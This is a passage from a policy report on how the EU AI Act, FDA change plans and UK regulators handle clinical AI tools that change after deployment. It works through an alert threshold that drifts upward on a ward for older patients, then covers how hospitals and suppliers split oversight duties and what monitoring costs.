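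Three of the postponed provisions directly concern systems that change. Article 15 covers high-risk systems that continue to learn after they go on the market. Their makers must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs, and must take suitable measures against such feedback loops. This could apply to a model whose mistaken predictions of death lead to deaths that then enter its training data. However, a model that its maker retrains by hand once a year may not "continue to learn" under the Act, even though the same loop can affect its training data.

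Article 43 requires a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". For systems that keep learning, it exempts changes that the maker defined at the first assessment and recorded in the technical documentation. This exemption resembles an American change plan, but Khan and Saeed point out that the law does not specify how detailed the definition must be, and that device law has no direct equivalent of a substantial modification. Until there are agreed standards, they would require a new assessment whenever retraining alters clinically relevant performance recorded in the documentation. This is their cautious interpretation rather than settled law, and it could discourage makers from releasing improvements they had not foreseen.

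Under Article 72 of the AI Act, the maker must collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life. The maker can do this as part of the surveillance that device law already requires. The Omnibus also lets the European Commission limit some of the Act's requirements where device law gives equivalent protection, so the duties may be lighter by 2028 than those now in the Act.

The United Kingdom has not yet made comparable changes. Its medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA, published the report of the *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026) in September and has since accepted all 44 recommendations. These include wider use of change plans and authorisation in stages, according to Mills & Reeve's *AI In Healthcare* (2026). Burges Salmon's *UK Regulation Of AI In Healthcare Will Move To Lifecycle Monitoring* (2026) notes that accepting the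 recommendations does not immediately change the law.

### One threshold under both sets of rules

Suppose a tool warns ward staff when a patient's risk of deteriorating within 12 hours reaches 20%. Its maker adds a feature that adjusts this threshold for each department, raising it by one percentage point in any month when staff override more than 60% of the alerts. On an understaffed ward for older patients, staff override 70% of the alerts, and after ten months the threshold is 30%. For every 100 deteriorations, the tool now warns staff of 65 instead of 80 and raises 200 false alarms instead of 400.

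In the United States, this tool is probably a medical device because it predicts an imminent event. The new feature could significantly affect safety, so the maker would need either a new application or an authorised change plan. The plan might keep every threshold between 18% and 24% and require the tool to detect at least 75% of deteriorations in each department. The FDA would review those limits once, and the maker would then test and document each adjustment as the plan required. A threshold of 30% would be outside the plan and probably need a new application.

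The maker may find it hard to run the department-level test. If a ward has 30 deteriorations a year and the tool detects about 75% of them, the margin of error is roughly 15 percentage points either way, so a year of records could not reliably distinguish acceptable performance from a serious decline. Combining similar wards would give a more precise figure but could hide the one ward where the threshold had risen too far.

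The rules are different when the hospital makes the adjustment, although the ward's patients would miss the same warnings either way. The FDA's guidance on change plans is for manufacturers, so a hospital that moves a threshold by hand, within the range the maker allows, does not need a plan of its own. It probably does not need anyone's approval either if its own staff write a filter that holds back alerts.

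Under current EU device law, a notified body would assess the tool, and the maker would need that body's agreement for significant changes. Once the AI Act's duties apply, the maker could define the permitted thresholds in advance under Article 43. The maker would also have to consider Article 15, because staff overrides change the threshold, which determines which alerts staff can override.

| | US device with an authorised plan | Filter built by a US hospital | EU device once the AI Act's duties apply |
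|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves the change? | The FDA, when it authorises the plan | Whoever the hospital chooses | A notified body, when it assesses the planned changes |
| Who tests it? | The maker, following the plan | The hospital, if it decides to | The maker, using data that may come from hospitals |
| Who reports problems? | The maker and the hospital report serious harm | Probably nobody has a federal duty specific to the filter | The hospital informs the maker, which reports serious incidents |

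Reporting is the weakest safeguard in every column. US hospitals must report a death to the FDA if a device may have contributed to it, and European manufacturers must report serious incidents to the authorities. But staff on the older patients' ward had sometimes seen patients deteriorate without an alert before, so they would have no reason to blame the software for a new case unless someone compared the patient's score with the original threshold.

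### Whether any rule requires a check on values

None of these rules requires anyone to ask whether clinicians or patients would accept 15 more missed deteriorations in exchange for 200 fewer false alarms. An American change plan must weigh benefits against risks, but the maker makes that value judgement and the FDA reviews it, usually before anyone knows how each department will respond. A plan with a pass mark of 65% would have allowed the new balance.

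Some requirements come closer to addressing drift from the values of designers and clinicians. The FDA expects a device to remain safe and effective for all the groups it is meant to serve, so a plan should detect a large loss of accuracy among older patients. The European rules on data and bias have a similar purpose. The AI Act also requires human oversight, including the ability to reject the system's output, but this helps little when the system fails to show an alert.

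Article 27 of the AI Act comes closest to a check on values. It requires public bodies and private providers of public services to assess how certain high-risk systems may affect people's fundamental rights, and to update the assessment when the relevant facts change. This duty covers systems that the Act lists by use, including those for emergency triage, but not systems that are high-risk only because they are medical devices. A public hospital might have to assess a tool that ranks emergency patients but not one that recommends blood thinners. Even where the duty applies, the assessment is better suited to finding discrimination than to deciding how many bleeds are acceptable to prevent one stroke.

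A general legal duty to keep a system "aligned with clinical values" would be difficult to enforce, because reasonable people disagree about those values. A narrower duty seems workable, under which the maker would state the balance of harms it had chosen and limit how far later versions could move from it. For the deterioration tool, the limit might be five more missed patients per 100 than under the version first authorised. If the number of missed patients rose evenly, this limit would have stopped the ward's threshold from rising above 23%. Makers could put such a limit in a change plan now, alongside van de Poel's requirement that people can see and reverse each change.

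### Duties of hospitals and suppliers

Hospitals still have much to check after a device is authorised. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Lunde, 2026) reports a search for evidence on every AI device the FDA had cleared by early December 2025. Only 34 were linked to registered prospective trials, and only three had been evaluated on outcomes that matter directly to patients, such as death or readmission. Some devices may have been tested in other ways, and some low-risk devices may not need such a trial. Still, these figures support the warning in *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI* that market authorisation is not sufficient evidence that a tool is safe, fair or suitable in a particular hospital.

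Dividing the remaining work is difficult because several kinds of responsibility overlap. *Beyond the algorithm* (Agyei, 2026) distinguishes legal liability, professional accountability, institutional governance and regulatory oversight, and describes an "accountability vacuum" when people do not assign these duties clearly or carry them out. In the threshold example, the doctor is responsible for the patient's care, the hospital for using the tool on that ward, and the maker for how the feature works. Each could reasonably assume that another was watching the threshold.

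In 2021, AMIA made recommendations meant to prevent this. It called for openness about training data and for standard descriptions of a tool's intended uses and limits, much like drug labels. It also wanted a body within each institution to govern the use of AI, an oversight system across institutions, and centres of excellence to develop and test adaptive tools.

AMIA's later *Proposed Policy Positions* (2026) is more specific about who should be involved. It describes four "loops" in which people oversee a system. In the design loop, clinicians and patients help shape the tool. In the clinical loop, a clinician accepts, changes or overrides its advice. The governance loop covers who approves the tool, on what evidence and with which trade-offs. The learning loop covers who monitors it, manages its updates and takes responsibility when the model changes.

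This scheme explains why a doctor's power to override advice is not enough. The doctor on the older patients' ward can reject an alert that appears, but only people in the governance and learning loops can find out that the threshold has risen. AMIA comes closer than the device rules to addressing values, because it expects someone to decide which trade-offs are acceptable. But these are proposals to policymakers and do not bind hospitals.

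*Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers* proposes dividing duties between the supplier and the hospital. The supplier may provide documents and updates, but the hospital authorises each use, names a clinician as the tool's owner and keeps its own record of the installed version. A new version, a changed data source or a redesigned workflow should prompt a new check, with more thorough checks for higher risks.

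The hospital can do this only if the supplier tells it what has changed. Khan and Saeed discuss a triage assistant that begins to rank patients differently when another company retrains the underlying language model. They recommend making the model's documentation a condition of purchase and including a contract clause on changes to the underlying model. In their example, the assistant goes back to its last validated version while the new one is tested.

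They also point out that under the EU AI Act, an organisation that gives a general-purpose model a medical purpose can take on the legal duties of a "provider", the company responsible for the system. A hospital could then be responsible for a model it cannot inspect, and it could not make the original developer supply the missing information unless their contract required it.

The contract for an adaptive tool should require advance notice of new model versions and of changes to thresholds, standing instructions and stored memory, and give the hospital time to compare the old and new advice. The hospital also needs the right to postpone an update, data on alerts that the system withheld, and access to an earlier version for a stated period. A small hospital may not have the bargaining power to get these terms alone, which is a good reason to buy jointly with others.

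### How many hospitals check their tools

Surveys suggest that testing before installation is common, but they give less information about what happens afterwards. TechTarget's *AI testing, validation common but inconsistent across healthcare providers* describes interviews with 27 US healthcare leaders in May and June 2026. Of the organisations that had installed AI from outside suppliers, 92% had evaluated it. Only 44% of leaders reported a dedicated place to test such tools. Organisations used "validation" to mean anything from checking that a tool fitted the workflow to tracking its accuracy and bias over time, so the 92% does not measure how many monitored their tools after installation.

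A larger national survey from 2023, which Nong and colleagues analysed in *Health Affairs* in 2025, is less reassuring. Among US hospitals that used predictive models, 61% had evaluated them for accuracy on their own data and 44% had evaluated them for bias. Hospitals with more money were more likely to run these evaluations. The survey is older, and evaluating a model once on local data is not the same as monitoring it continuously.

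Clinicians often do not know what rules apply. In March 2026 the polling firm Ipsos questioned 355 US doctors and nurses for a survey published by Wolters Kluwer Health, which sells clinical information products. TechTarget's *Survey* reports that 27% knew of a published policy on generative AI at their organisation. Of those, 22% knew of a policy that set out the responsibilities of clinicians and AI tools, which is about 6% of everyone questioned. Other organisations may have had policies their staff had not noticed, but clinicians who do not know about a policy cannot use it to find out where to report a change in a tool's advice.

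*AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, November 2026) makes the stronger claim that human oversight "vanishes the moment the software goes live". Yesil bases this on a review of 12 studies of clinical AI. Nearly all the studies had involved doctors during development and testing, but none reported a formal mechanism for continuing oversight by clinicians after installation. The article does not give the review's title, authors or journal, so readers cannot check its methods or wording, and the claim remains unverified.

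Even if the count is right, it does not support that conclusion. A study that reports no oversight mechanism may come from a hospital that has one, especially if the study is about how the tool was developed. Twelve studies are also very few. If one installation in five had formal clinician oversight, a random sample of 12 would include none of them about 7% of the time. The absence is not universal either, since Northwell Health held focus groups with doctors and changed its tool for blood clots after installation. The review could show at most that published studies seldom describe what clinicians do once a system is in use. That would still be a serious omission, because other hospitals learn from those studies.

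### The cost of oversight and the cost of outdated advice

Monitoring takes more staff time per patient at a small hospital because much of the work is the same whatever the hospital's size. Suppose that checking one tool properly takes 80 hours of staff time a year. That is about six seconds per admission for a hospital with 50,000 admissions a year, but almost two and a half minutes for one with 2,000. The smaller hospital may also have ten such tools and nobody trained to assess them. TechTarget describes interviews in which 11 of 27 leaders named limits on money, time, staff or other resources as a main obstacle to their AI plans. These limits are probably tightest at small hospitals.

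Small hospitals should not simply freeze their software. The four systems that Kopanitsa followed lost calibration even though nobody changed them, and a frozen tool can also keep recommending a treatment after better evidence supports a different one. If regulators make each improvement expensive to release, patients may be safe from a bad update but remain exposed to an old error, which a hospital that cannot monitor updates may also fail to notice.

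Hospitals would spend less time on checks if they shared the work. If 40 hospitals each spend 80 hours a year checking the same tool, they use 3,200 hours. If the supplier or a regional group spends 200 hours on the common analysis and each hospital spends ten on local checks, the total is 600. The central team could measure accuracy and compare versions, while each hospital counted its alerts and had a clinician read a few cases in which the advice had changed. Local checks are still necessary because the central team cannot see when staff on one ward override alerts due to a shortage of nurses.

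Oversight should also depend on what a change can do. An update that corrects a unit of measurement needs a quick test. One that alters who gets a warning needs clinical review, and a threshold that adjusts automatically needs limits and regular checks for as long as it is in use. A hospital that cannot provide those checks should turn off the automatic adjustment and accept only versions that others have tested. It should also set a deadline for reviewing or withdrawing the version in use.
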